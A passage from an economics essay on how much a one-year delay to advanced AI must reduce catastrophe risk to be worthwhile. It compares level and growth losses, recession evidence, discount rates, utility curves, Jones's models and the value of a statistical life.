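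One reader of Ord's essay made a similar point about progress in general, that nobody can advance or delay science, institutions and morals all by the same amount. A delay to AI would hold back one technology while work on safety and much else continued. This changes the answer in an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, where technology makes the world more dangerous but protective policies and tools improve over time regardless of technology. Permanently faster technological growth can then make catastrophe certain where there was some chance of survival, because the dangers arrive before the protection does.

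## What if the lost growth is never made up?

In the reference economy, a year's delay that only postpones the boom breaks even if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by 0.64 percentage points. If the delay also permanently lowered income to 5% below the postponed path, income per person ten years from now would be about $95,400, compared with $100,400 if the delay only postponed the boom and $108,700 after an immediate launch.

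Under log utility, a 5% cut in income costs 0.051 units of wellbeing a year, because ln 0.95 is about −0.051. At a 2% discount rate, this adds up to 0.051/0.02, or about 2.6 units. A later launch that succeeds is then worth 548.4 units instead of 551, and the break-even formula gives

Δ* = 516.55 / (0.9802 × 548.4) − 0.95 ≈ 0.0109

or 1.09 percentage points. The required risk reduction rises by 70%, even though 2.6 units is worth only about five months of life at today's standard. Each further 1% of income lost for good adds roughly another 0.09 points.

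Now suppose the delay instead permanently lowers the boom's growth rate from 10% a year to 9.9%. The boom's contribution to the value of a successful launch falls from 0.10/0.02², or 250 units, to 0.099/0.02², or 247.5. The later launch is worth 548.5 units, and the break-even is 1.08 points, almost the same as for the 5% level loss.

### Converting slower growth into lost income

The match follows from a simple rule. Call the discount rate ρ (rho). If a delay lowers the logarithm of income by x in every future year, it costs x units a year, and the discounted total is x/ρ. If it instead lowers the growth rate by ε (epsilon), it costs nothing at the launch, ε units after one year, 2ε after two years and so on. The discounted total of that rising series is ε/ρ². The two losses are equally bad when

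x = ε/ρ

With ε at 0.001 and ρ at 0.02, x is 0.05, which means a cut in income of about 5%. (The exact figure is 4.9%, which is why the two break-evens differ slightly.)

The rule works because, at a 2% discount rate, the average future year, weighted by how much each year counts, is 50 years away. After 50 years, growth that is a tenth of a point slower leaves income 5% lower. The slowdown is therefore as bad as an immediate, permanent 5% loss of income. At a 1% rate, the average year is 100 years away, and the same slowdown is as bad as an immediate, permanent loss of nearly 10%. As long as growth never ends, a lower discount rate makes slower growth look worse relative to such a loss.

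Losing a full percentage point of growth does far more damage. If the boom runs at 9%, the rule makes this equivalent to a permanent 39% cut in income, and the value of a later success falls to 526 units. Discounting that by a year and adding the value of the waiting year gives 521.5 units for a delayed launch that is certain to succeed. An immediate launch with a 5% chance of killing everyone is worth 522.5. The break-even risk reduction is about 5.2 percentage points, more than the whole baseline risk, so even eliminating the risk would not justify the delay.

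That conclusion depends on the baseline risk. If the risk were 10%, the delay would have to reduce it by about 4.9 points to break even, which a very successful year of safety work could in principle achieve. If the risk is 5%, the delay cannot be justified once it costs about 0.96 points of growth, or 38% of income.

It is hard to believe that humanity should accept a one-in-twenty chance of extinction to avoid growing at 9%. Income would still double about every eight years, and after a century of boom, people would be 8,000 times richer than at the launch, instead of 22,000 times. Under log utility, the difference between those two fortunes matters as much as the difference between $40,000 and $109,000 a year today. The 5.2-point figure depends on this assumption, which does not hold under bounded utility, and on the assumption that growth never stops.

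### What happens at the ceiling

If growth stops once people are about 55 times richer than today, the two losses are no longer alike. The table gives the reduction in catastrophe risk needed to break even, in percentage points. In the last column, every year counts equally, and civilisation lasts a million years and ends on the same date whether or not AI is delayed.

| Effect of the delay | No ceiling, 2% discount rate | Ceiling, 2% discount rate | Ceiling, a million years, no discounting |
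|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Time shift only | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.000027 |
| Time shift and 5% level loss | 1.09 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Time shift and growth of 9.9% | 1.08 | 0.52 | 0.000035 |
| Time shift and growth of 9% | 5.2 | 1.5 | 0.00011 |

A growth loss does so much harm in the first column because the gap between the slower and faster economies keeps widening. With a ceiling, the gap widens only until the faster economy stops growing, then closes as the slower one catches up. An economy growing at 9.9% reaches the ceiling about five months after one growing at 10%. Each person loses a total of 0.8 units before then and nothing afterward. Even at 9%, the delay is only about four and a half years. The slowdown that no safety work could justify in the first column is now worthwhile if it reduces the risk by about one in a million.

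The level loss lasts as long as civilisation does, because it lowers the ceiling. Each year at the ceiling is worth 9.95 units instead of 10, a loss of about 51,000 units over a million years. A catastrophe would destroy about ten million units, so the level loss is roughly half a percent of that. To make up for it, the delay must reduce the risk of catastrophe by about half a percentage point, however long the future lasts. This is roughly 14,000 times the reduction needed to make up for the slowdown to 9.9%.

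Ord's formulas for changes to humanity's future give the same result. The loss from a permanent slow-down depends on how much better the final year is than the average year. In a future that spends all but its first 40 years at the ceiling, the final year is worth 10 units and the average year 9.99992, so the loss is almost zero. A fixed loss in every year, however, grows in proportion to the length of the future.

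The break-even is half a percentage point only if the delay lowers the economy's ceiling, and it is not obvious how a year's wait could do that. If physical resources set the ceiling, an economy that starts 5% behind reaches it half a year later, and the break-even is about 5 in ten million. Such a loss is temporary by Ord's test of whether the same thing would have happened later anyway. Ord's examples of changes that could last include saving something irreplaceable and improving humanity's values before they become locked in. A delay could make those values better or worse, so it isn't clear that this possibility counts against waiting.

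### Lasting losses after recessions

Nobody has data on a worldwide pause in AI, but economists have studied whether economies recover from other interruptions. In textbook models, output returns to its old trend after a recession. The alternative is hysteresis, in which a temporary shock can permanently change the path of output.

*Growth Dynamics* (Cerra and Saxena, 2008) tested this with data from 190 countries. The paper estimated how each year's growth depended on earlier growth and on whether the country had suffered a crisis, then added up the effects to trace the level of output afterward. Output stayed about 5% lower after a balance of payments crisis, in which a country runs short of foreign money, 10% lower after a banking crisis, and 15% lower when the two struck together. Countries partly rebounded from civil wars but did not rebound significantly from financial crises. *The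 Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (Cerra and Saxena, 2018) used data from 1974 to 2012 to extend the finding to every type of recession, including those that began with small mistakes in domestic policy.

*Is Economic Recovery a Myth?* (2010) shows that this method's estimates are highly sensitive to errors in the underlying model of growth. But a method designed to be less sensitive to such errors, applied to 99 countries, still puts the loss from an average banking crisis at about 10%, with little recovery. American recessions are a partial exception. Cerra, Fatás and Saxena, in *Hysteresis and Business Cycles*, review research which finds that output largely recovers in the US but very little in other countries.

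*Estimating Hysteresis Effects in Times of Crises* (Cerra, Hakamada and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 193 countries between 1960 and 2019 and finds that a banking crisis permanently lowers output by 7.5%. The loss is 12% in advanced economies and 7% in emerging ones. Investment stays 20% below its old path, research spending 10% and productivity 5%. After the 2008 crisis, about half of the lasting fall in productivity was associated with the early drop in investment. One explanation is that firms get new technology by buying new machines, so when they stop buying machines, they also stop adopting the technology.

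None of these losses comes close to the 38% that would make a delay impossible to justify in the reference economy. If a delay did as much harm as a typical banking crisis, the 7.5% level loss would raise the break-even risk reduction to about 1.3 percentage points, and the 12% loss in advanced economies would raise it to about 1.8.

The evidence for slower growth is weaker. Blanchard, Cerutti and Summers (2015), in *Inflation and Activity*, examined 122 recessions in 23 advanced countries. For each recession, they extended the earlier output trend, leaving out the last two years before the recession in case those were a boom, and lowered it to allow for the general decline in growth since the 1960s. They compared this adjusted trend with actual output three to seven years after the recession ended. On average across their methods, output was still below trend in 69% of cases, and in 33%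 the gap was widening, as it would if growth had permanently slowed.

These patterns don't prove that the recessions caused the losses. People may cut their spending because they realise that growth prospects have worsened, in which case the worse prospects caused the recession. A rise in oil prices may cause both the recession and the weak years that follow. A widening gap followed 76% of the recessions that came with higher oil prices, which suggests that such shared causes matter.

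To get closer to cause and effect, Blanchard and colleagues looked at 28 recessions that accompanied deliberate attempts to bring down inflation with much higher interest rates. Output stayed below trend after 63% of them, but the gap widened after only 20%. So lasting losses in the level of output are still common in the cases where the cause is clearest, but many of the apparent losses in growth disappear. They also find lasting growth losses hard to explain, because a recession would have to permanently reduce research or the movement of workers and money to better uses. They doubt that this happens after as many as a third of all recessions.

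### If ideas get harder to find

Growth theory gives a further reason to expect level losses. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, starts from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once, so income per person depends on the total stock of ideas. Call that stock A and the amount of research R. In a slightly simplified version of Jones's model,

growth rate of A = R / Aᵇ

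where b measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

If b is zero, as Paul Romer assumed in his 1990 model, research alone sets the growth rate, so a permanent cut in research slows growth forever. If b is above zero, the effect wears off. Less research leaves the world with fewer ideas than it would have had, but more of the easier discoveries remain to be made. Growth recovers to the rate that the growth of research can support, and income ends up on a lower path parallel to the old one.

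The difference greatly changes the break-even. Suppose a badly managed delay permanently cut research by 10%, about as much as Cerra and colleagues find after a banking crisis. Suppose also that income rises in proportion to ideas, and that research would otherwise have grown fast enough to sustain the 10% boom. In the Romer case, growth falls to 9% and the break-even is 5.2 points. If b is 3, income ends up only 3.5% lower and the break-even is 0.93 points. If b is 0.2, income eventually ends up 41% lower, but the loss builds up over so many decades that the break-even is about 2.9 points.

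All three values of b appear in the debate. *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones 1995) argues against zero on the grounds that American growth rates showed no large, lasting changes, although the number of scientists and engineers had grown exponentially. If research alone set the growth rate, growth should have sped up enormously. More recent estimates that Jones cites put b at about 3 for the US economy as a whole and about 0.2 for computer chips. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but by the end of the period each doubling took 18 times as much research as in the early 1970s. For corn and soybeans, b is as high as 6 or 7.

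In some newer versions of Romer's theory, however, a growing economy creates more product lines, and researchers spread out among them. Total research can then rise without speeding up growth, because the amount per product stays the same. A policy that raised research on each product would still have a lasting effect on growth. *R&D policy and Schumpeterian growth*, which tests the theories on American manufacturing industries, finds that tax credits for research have long-lasting effects on growth, while subsidies raise it only in the short run. Jones doubts this family of theories because ideas also seem to get harder to find within individual products and firms. The balance of evidence favours Jones, though the low figure for chips is a reason to doubt that the whole-economy average applies to AI.

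A one-year delay cuts research only temporarily, which makes a growth loss even less likely. In a Romer-type model, a lost year of research leaves the economy on a permanently lower path, but growth continues at its old rate. In Jones's model, even the gap in income eventually closes if research returns to its original schedule, because the missed ideas are easier to find than the ones beyond them. During a 10% boom, the gap would halve in about two years if b were 3, and in about 35 years if it were 0.2. But AI systems would presumably do much of that research, and they would arrive a year late, so catching up would again depend on extra computing power.

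A one-year delay can permanently lower the growth rate only if research stays lower after the delay ends and ideas don't get harder to find. The widening gaps in output that Blanchard and colleagues found don't show whether this ever happens, because they measured output for only a few years. Over that period, an economy moving slowly to a lower path would look the same as one whose growth had permanently slowed.

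Such slides can take centuries. Jones calculates that when a permanent change in research raises the growth of ideas from 1% to 2%, growth takes 14 years to fall halfway back to 1% if b is 3, and about 200 years if b is 0.2. Jones attributes more than 80% of American growth per person since the 1950s to changes that raise the level of income in the long run but not its growth rate, such as more schooling and a larger share of people doing research. For someone who discounts at 2%, a level effect that takes two centuries to arrive matters nearly as much as a growth effect.

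### From recessions to an AI delay

In a recession, people lose jobs and firms lose credit that they already had, whereas a one-year delay to AI leaves the existing economy growing at 2%. Suphaphiphat and Shi (2022), in *Economic Scarring Channels*, studied 192 countries and found that the size of the lasting damage depends partly on the nature of the shock. There is no obvious reason why postponing a new technology should do as much damage as a bank run.

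*Estimating Hysteresis Effects* (Furlanetto, Lepetit and colleagues, 2025) finds that when a fall in demand permanently lowers output, it does so by reducing employment and investment. More people stay out of work for long periods or stop looking, while output per worker hardly changes. If recessions do lasting damage mainly in this way, they are a poor guide to the effects of an AI delay, which need not put anybody out of work. The drop in productivity that Cerra and colleagues report is more relevant, because a pause could discourage investment in chips and power stations in much the same way. The two results are hard to reconcile, so the recession evidence only weakly supports a level loss from an AI delay.

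A delay could still cause a recession directly. If investors had borrowed heavily to build data centres and a sudden pause left them idle, the result might resemble an ordinary financial crisis. A 10% chance of a crisis that permanently lowered income by 7.5% would add about 0.07 points to the break-even. Announcing the delay well in advance would probably reduce that chance, as would letting companies keep running their existing models.

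A different weakness of the evidence on growth theory is that it comes from a world where people do the research, so the number of researchers ultimately depends on population. Jones points out that growth could speed up if machines replaced people in finding ideas. The reference economy assumes something like this, since 10% growth forever is far outside anything in the data. The number of AI researchers could grow as fast as computing power, and nobody knows whether ideas would get harder for them to find at the same rate as for human scientists. Past estimates of b are a reasonable starting point, but they can't rule out that a small, lasting obstacle to AI research would have large effects for a very long time.

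If the delay really ends after a year, the time shift is the best starting assumption, and a level loss of a few percent is a cautious allowance for idle factories and scattered teams. The greater danger is that rules written for twelve months can stay in force longer, and companies that profit from them may lobby to keep them. In expected value, a 10% chance that leftover rules would cut growth from 10% to 9% forever is as bad as a certain cut to 9.9%. That chance would raise the break-even risk reduction from 0.64 to 1.08 percentage points without a ceiling, and from 0.41 to about 0.52 with one. Governments could avoid much of that cost if the rules expired automatically unless they voted to renew them.

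## How do the discount rate and the value of extra income change the answer?

Most of the figures so far use a 2% discount rate and log utility. Both are value judgements, and people can reasonably reject either. The table gives the break-even risk reduction in the reference economy, in percentage points, for three discount rates and both kinds of utility. In every case, growth never stops and the baseline risk is 5%.

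| Effect of the delay | Log, 0.5% | Log, 2% | Log, 5% | Bounded, 0.5% | Bounded, 2% | Bounded, 5% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Time shift only | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Time shift and 5% level loss | 0.48 | 1.09 | 1.40 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Time shift and growth of 9.9% | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.02 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

Under bounded utility, a year lived at c times today's income is worth 7 − 1/c units. A year at today's income is still worth 6, but no amount of money can raise it above 7. During the boom, 1/c shrinks by 10% a year, and discounting at 2% brings the total to 12%, so a launch that succeeds today is worth

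W₀ = 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7

The later launch is worth 341.8 and the waiting year is worth 5.95, so the break-even reduction in risk is 0.10 points. The boom adds only about 42 units to the 300 that today's standard of living would be worth if it continued forever. Under log utility, the boom adds 250.

### Why patient people need less safety

Measured in units of wellbeing, impatient people lose less from a delay than patient people do, because the income gap lasts forever and impatient people give less weight to its later years. Under log utility, the expected loss from a delay that postpones growth without adding safety is 14.9 units at a discount rate of 0.5%, 3.5 units at 2% and 1.2 units at 5%.

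But a patient person also has far more to lose from a catastrophe. Seen from today, a successful launch next year is worth about 5,180 units at a discount rate of 0.5%, 540 at 2% and 153 at 5%. One percentage point of safety is worth about 52 units to the most patient person and 1.5 to the least patient. The break-even reduction in risk, in percentage points, is the cost of the delay divided by the value of one point. It gets smaller as the discount rate falls, because the value of a point rises faster than the cost of the delay.

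The same thing happens with a permanent level loss. It amounts to 0.051/ρ units, where ρ is the discount rate, while the boom is worth 0.10/ρ². Halving ρ doubles the loss but quadruples the value of the boom.

A permanent loss of growth costs 0.001/ρ², where ρ is the discount rate, so as ρ falls, this cost rises as fast as the value of the boom. Slower growth adds 0.74 percentage points to the break-even risk reduction for a time shift at a discount rate of 0.5%, 0.44 points at 2% and 0.24 points at 5%. The increase at lower rates almost exactly offsets the fall in the cost of the time shift, so the total stays near one point. If the discount rate were almost zero, the total would still be 0.96 points, because nearly all the value of the future would come from growth and the slowdown would remove 1% of it.

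### Why a ceiling on wellbeing shrinks every figure

The yearly loss from postponing the boom shrinks as people get richer under bounded utility, but not under log utility. With bounded utility, a year's delay lowers utility by about 0.08 units a year at first, 0.03 after ten years of boom and less than 0.002 after forty. A slowdown to 9.9% growth matters even less, because it noticeably lowers income only once people are so rich that extra income barely benefits them.

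The mathematician Frank Ramsey (1928) asked in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* how much of its income a nation should save if every generation counts equally. He assumed that enjoyment has a maximum, which he called "Bliss", and credited John Maynard Keynes with a short way to find the answer. If a nation saves a little less this year, it reaches every later stage slightly late. The loss is the time lost multiplied by the difference between Bliss and present enjoyment, which is the same rule as Ord's formula for a delay.

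In the reference economy, the time lost is 0.8 years and the difference is 7 − 6, so a delay before a successful launch costs about 0.8 units. If the launch fails, people gain the waiting year, worth 6 units. With a 5% chance of failure, the expected cost is about 0.45 units, which is less than a month of life at today's standard, or 0.32 units at a 2% discount rate. The waiting year is worth so much that a year's delay would be worthwhile at a baseline risk above about 10%, even without any progress on safety. Under log utility, the risk would have to be above 40%.

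Even if a successful launch immediately gave everyone as much wealth as they could ever use, the break-even risk reduction would rise only from 0.10 to 0.18 points at a 2% discount rate.

Choosing between log and bounded utility is difficult because both have implausible consequences. Log utility puts no limit on how much money can improve a life, so a large enough fortune could justify almost any risk. Ramsey dismissed unlimited enjoyment because he thought economic causes alone could never provide it. But under bounded utility, even unlimited wealth makes a year only a sixth better than an average American's year today. Someone who expects AI to transform human life as well as make people richer could reasonably think this limit is too low.

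Values of γ between 1 and 2 give intermediate results. With γ = 1.25, the ceiling is 10 units, two-thirds above today's level, and at a 2% discount rate a time shift breaks even at 0.34 points. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018), a survey of economists who have published on discounting, gives some support to values near the bottom of this range. The median and the most common answer for γ were both 1, which is log utility, and the mean was 1.35. But the respondents were advising on public projects in a slowly growing world and probably had fairness between generations in mind, so their answers provide little evidence about whether people would still benefit from becoming a thousand times richer.

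### Jones's two models

*The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), the published version of the 2023 working paper behind the reference economy, examines when the world should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In both of the paper's models, the answer depends heavily on γ.

In the simpler model, society chooses how long to use an AI that raises growth to 10% but carries a yearly risk of extinction. All the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and the survivors then live at the new income forever. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as

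g/δ > v(c)

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. As people get richer, v(c) rises, because they have more to live for and less need of money.

With a yearly risk of 1%, g/δ is 10, so society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, up from six today. Under log utility, income has to rise 55-fold before v(c), the value of a year of life, reaches ten. That takes 40 years and brings a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, a 57% rise in income is enough, so society stops after 4.5 years, at a 4% risk of extinction. With γ = 3, it stops after 2.4 years, at a 2% risk.

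If the yearly risk is 2% instead, g/δ is 5, which is below six, so society shouldn't use the AI at all, whatever γ is. Jones says both risk figures are made up. The example shows how badly a policy based on log utility could go wrong if someone misjudged the risk by one percentage point.

The answer also differs between rich and poor people. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only two and a half years of their own consumption. At a yearly risk of 2%, that person would want to use the AI for a while even though the average American would not.

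The richer model is closer to the reference economy. Society decides once whether to adopt an AI that kills everyone immediately with some probability and otherwise raises growth from 2% to 10% forever. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year after allowing for births, and a mortality rate of 1% raises the effective rate to 2%. The cutoff is the highest one-time risk at which adopting the AI is still better than never having it. Jones also calculates cutoffs for a "singularity" (immediate infinite consumption) and for an AI that halves mortality, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

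| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity | Singularity, mortality halved |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In Jones's model, if γ is 1 or below, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, and it is a good reason to doubt log utility (γ = 1) for gambles this large. If γ is 2, infinite consumption is worth only slightly more risk than 10% growth, because both bring people close to the maximum possible utility.

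Longer life is worth far more than extra income, because money can raise the value of a single year only up to a ceiling, while longer life adds years. Halving mortality lowers the effective discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, so a life at the ceiling is worth 7/0.015, or 467 units, instead of 350. Part of the gain comes from a larger population, because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed while fewer people die. But Jones also gives an example with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, in which doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

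In Jones's model, the effect of a lower discount rate depends on whether AI also reduces mortality. When Jones cuts the rate from 1% to −0.45%, the singularity cutoff for γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI only makes people richer, because a catastrophe would destroy a future that now counts for more. If AI also halves mortality, the cutoff rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because the effective discount rate with AI is then only 0.05%, which makes the future with AI far more valuable than the one without it.

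### Now or never is a different choice

Jones's 4.9%, like Growiec and Prettner's limits, applies to a choice between AI now and no AI ever, where refusing the gamble means losing the entire boom. It is therefore not the amount by which a delay has to reduce the risk. For the same economy, with γ = 2 and an effective discount rate of 2%, a one-year delay breaks even if it reduces the risk by 0.10 percentage points.

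A person can therefore accept a large risk and still be willing to wait for a small improvement. Suppose the baseline risk is 30%. Under log utility, launching immediately is better than never launching, because the risk is below the cutoff of about 36%. But a year's delay would still be worthwhile if it reduced the risk to 29.8%.

The two questions can have opposite answers. With γ = 2, a baseline risk of 5% is just above Jones's cutoff, so never launching is worth slightly more (325.0 units) than launching now (324.6). A one-year delay that did not reduce the risk would be worth the least (324.3), because the world would miss a year of the boom and then face the same risk.

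Jones notes in the conclusion that it may be best to delay AI until the risk can be lowered, and that the cutoffs apply once no further reduction is possible, but the models leave this option out. Including it changes how much the health benefits matter. With γ = 2, a year's delay would have to reduce the risk by 0.10 percentage points to be worthwhile if AI only raised growth, and by 0.56 points if it also halved mortality. The larger figure is still a small fraction of the 29% risk that Jones would accept to avoid losing those benefits forever.

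### Should later wellbeing count for less?

Ramsey thought discounting later enjoyments was "ethically indefensible" and arose from weakness of the imagination. Nicholas Stern took much the same position in the *Stern Review*, a 2006 report on climate change for the British government. The report discounted future welfare at 0.1% a year, and only to allow for the chance that humanity would become extinct for a reason other than climate change. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern argue in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* (2018) that giving a life less weight because it begins later is discrimination by date of birth.

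Ramsey may have been less strict about discounting in private. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023), an earlier talk he gave to a Cambridge society seems to express a different attitude to the future. The economist Ken-Ichi Akao suggests that Ramsey was describing a personal discount rate in the talk and a public one in the paper. This matters for AI because people who discount their own future may not want a government to discount the welfare of people who haven't been born.

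William Nordhaus, an economist who built one of the first models of climate policy, objected that most of the report's conclusions depended on Stern's low discount rate. In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2006) calculated that the best carbon price for 2005 was $17 a ton with the usual rate, which started at 3%, but $159 with Stern's. He also imagined a small flaw in the climate that would reduce each year's output by 0.01% from 2200 onwards. At Stern's rate, it would be worth giving up 15% of a year's world consumption today to remove that flaw, which Nordhaus called absurd.

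This example is a strong objection to combining low discounting with log utility, but a weaker one to spending to prevent extinction. In it, people today would make a large sacrifice for much richer descendants. The *Stern Review* expected consumption per person to grow from $7,600 to $94,000 by 2200. People can refuse that sacrifice because money does less good for the rich, without caring any less about their descendants' lives. The objection is weaker for extinction because those descendants would never exist, rather than being slightly poorer.

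Nordhaus's related objection, that low discounting puts today's decisions on a "hair-trigger", is harder to answer. At Stern's rate, it would be worth paying almost 2% of current income to remove just a 10% chance of the same flaw, compared with about 0.0002% at conventional rates. A small change in a guess about the distant future could then reverse a trillion-dollar decision. Similarly, at very low discount rates, the break-even risk reduction for AI delay is smaller than any change researchers could hope to measure, so the decision depends on little more than whether they think a year's work would help at all.

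### Koopmans's arguments for impatience

The economist Tjalling Koopmans gave two more arguments for discounting, which Kenneth Arrow later defended. One is that treating all generations equally requires too much sacrifice from people today. In Ramsey's own example, a family with an income of £500 should save about £300. Arrow thought it morally unacceptable to demand this much saving from any generation. A one-year AI delay would require a much smaller sacrifice, but treating generations equally could also justify another delay each year for as long as safety kept improving.

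Koopmans also argues that equal treatment can be logically incoherent if the future has no end. If the first generation can invest some of its income, and each dollar invested produces a small return every year forever, then without discounting the total return outweighs any finite sacrifice. Whatever amount the generation invests, short of everything it has, it would do better to invest more, so there is no best choice.

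Chichilnisky and colleagues reply that humanity will not last forever. They count each generation equally but multiply its wellbeing by the probability that it will exist. This gives a finite total and coherent choices if the expected number of people who will ever live is finite and nobody's wellbeing can be infinitely good or bad. The second condition supports bounded utility, though it would also allow a ceiling far higher than 7. They add that Koopmans seems to have had a single consumer's choices in mind, and that impatience about one's own life is no reason to favour one generation over another.

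### The same climate policy, different answers about AI

Nordhaus found that the discount rate and γ can't be chosen independently if a model is to match how people actually save. In the simplest growth theory, with a stable population,

return on capital = discount rate + γ × growth

With a 5% return and 2% growth, log utility (γ = 1) requires a discount rate of 3%, while a discount rate of zero requires γ = 2.5. Nordhaus's full climate model fitted the data with a rate of 0.1% and γ = 2.25, and gave a carbon price of about $20, close to the original $17. The lower rate gave future people more weight, but the higher γ largely offset this by giving less weight to extra income for people who would already be rich.

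For a delay to AI, the two changes reinforce each other, because a lower discount rate makes survival more valuable and a higher γ makes the boom less valuable. With log utility and a constant 3% discount rate, a time shift in the reference economy breaks even if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by 0.73 percentage points. With a rate of 0.1% and γ = 2.25, it breaks even at about 0.004 points, or roughly one in 23,000. These two sets of assumptions imply almost the same carbon price, but their break-even risk reductions for AI differ by a factor of about 170. Stern's own combination of 0.1% and log utility gives 0.07 points.

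Surveys show the same pattern. Among the economists surveyed by Drupp and colleagues, the median discount rate on wellbeing was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%. The most common answer was zero, and 38% chose a rate between zero and 0.1%, but a few went as high as 8%. More than three-quarters found a 2% discount rate on money acceptable, but 2% is well above the median rate for wellbeing. The 0.5% columns of the table are closer to what a typical economist in the survey would choose.

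Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, put the same questions to philosophers. The philosophers had a lower median discount rate on wellbeing, 0.075%, and a higher median γ, 1.25. In a climate model these differences cancelled out, and both groups' medians implied a cost of around $220 per ton of carbon dioxide. In the reference economy, the break-even for a time shift is 0.29 points with the economists' medians and 0.02 with the philosophers'.

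The philosophers' figure is less reliable, because only 14 of them gave a discount rate and ten gave a value for γ. None of them chose the exact combination of discount rate and γ used to calculate it. Three of the ten who answered both questions chose a discount rate of zero and γ = 2, which in an endless future would make the break-even risk reduction almost zero.

### Can impatience justify speed?

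In the Forethought essay on advancing progress, Ord objects to using discounting to show that faster progress is good. A society that discounts heavily would approve of speeding up progress even if this also brought humanity's end closer, because the year lost at the end is too far away to count. Ord calls this "robbing tomorrow to pay for today" and finds it a very troubling reason to want progress.

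This objection applies to much of the 0.64-point figure, because at a 2% discount rate the date when history ends hardly affects it. But if that date is fixed, even someone with no impatience, who counts every year equally, should regret the time lost to a delay. Discounting makes that loss smaller. It raises the break-even risk reduction only because it also shrinks the value of survival.

Defenders of discounting can answer that people have special obligations to those close to them. One philosopher in the survey by Nesje and colleagues thought it acceptable, and often required, to give more weight to those "nearer and dearer to us". Another said that time has no moral significance in itself. An economist wanted to give some deference to people's actual preferences, which would make a democratic government somewhat impatient.

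The appeal to special obligations is reasonable, but a yearly discount rate expresses those obligations poorly. At 2%, a parent would count a year of their newborn daughter's life at age 70 only a quarter as much as a year of a stranger's life now, even though the daughter already exists. If the reason for discounting is that existing people have a stronger claim than those who may come later, it would be more accurate to give existing people extra weight directly and count all the years of their lives equally.

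## What would the value governments place on a life imply?

Governments already weigh money against the risk of death when they decide whether to require safer roads or cleaner air. Their method uses the value of a statistical life (VSL) and at first seems to need neither a utility curve nor a forecast of the distant future.

Researchers can estimate a VSL by asking people how much they would pay for a small cut in their risk of death. They can also look at what people already spend on smoke detectors and safer cars, or how much extra they earn for dangerous jobs. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) drew its standard figure of $7.4 million, in 2006 dollars, from 26 studies, 21 of which looked at wages. The EPA stresses in *Mortality Risk Valuation* that a VSL is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. The US Department of Transportation now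 uses $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million in 2012, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), so $10 million is a fairly low figure for an American life.

To judge a new rule, an agency multiplies the VSL by the number of deaths it expects the rule to prevent, then compares the result with the rule's cost. In January 2026, however, the EPA said it would stop putting a money value on health when it sets limits on air pollution and would consider only the costs to industry (Feldscher 2026, *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*). Applied to AI, that approach would rule out any delay that cost money, however many lives it saved.

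### Dividing the cost of delay by the VSL

Suppose a delay costs each person C dollars and lowers everyone's chance of dying in a catastrophe by Δ. The extra safety is worth Δ × VSL to each person, so the delay breaks even when

Δ* = C / VSL

For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, the 8% income gap in the reference economy is a loss of $3,200 a year. With a VSL of $10 million and no discounting, the results are:

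| How long the income gap lasts | Cost per person | Break-even (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 year | $3,200 | 0.03 |
| 10 years | $32,000 | 0.32 |
| 40 years | $128,000 | 1.28 |

A 40-year-old American can expect to live roughly 40 more years, so the last row shows what that person would lose if the gap were permanent. Discounting at 2% a year lowers the figure to about 0.88 points.

Under log utility, losing 8% of a large income hurts no more than losing 8% of a small one, so the loss can be valued at $3,200 a year even though the gap would be more than $160,000 a year after forty years of boom. Adding up the dollars at face value would give a forty-year loss of about $1.6 million and a break-even of 16 percentage points. But that would assume a dollar does as much good for a millionaire as for someone living on $40,000, so the VSL method still requires choosing a utility curve.

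The formula also leaves out the value of the year spent waiting, which is $250,000 per person if the launch then fails. At a 5% baseline risk, this averages $12,500 per person and lowers the break-even risk reduction for a forty-year income gap to about 1.15 percentage points. If the income gap lasted only one year, the year of waiting would be worth more than the lost income, so the delay would be worthwhile even without any progress on safety.

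### Jones's case for spending on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the VSL to estimate how much to spend on making AI safer. He starts with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans responded by cutting back economic activity, which cost nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. Jones gives this comparison limited weight because the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. He then argues more directly from the VSL. At $10 million a life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000).

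In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for one period, usually ten years. At the end of it, AI either kills everyone or does not. If N people each spend x on safety, the probability of extinction is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that money can remove, and α measures how well the spending works. People should keep spending until the last dollar does as much good through safety as it would through consumption.

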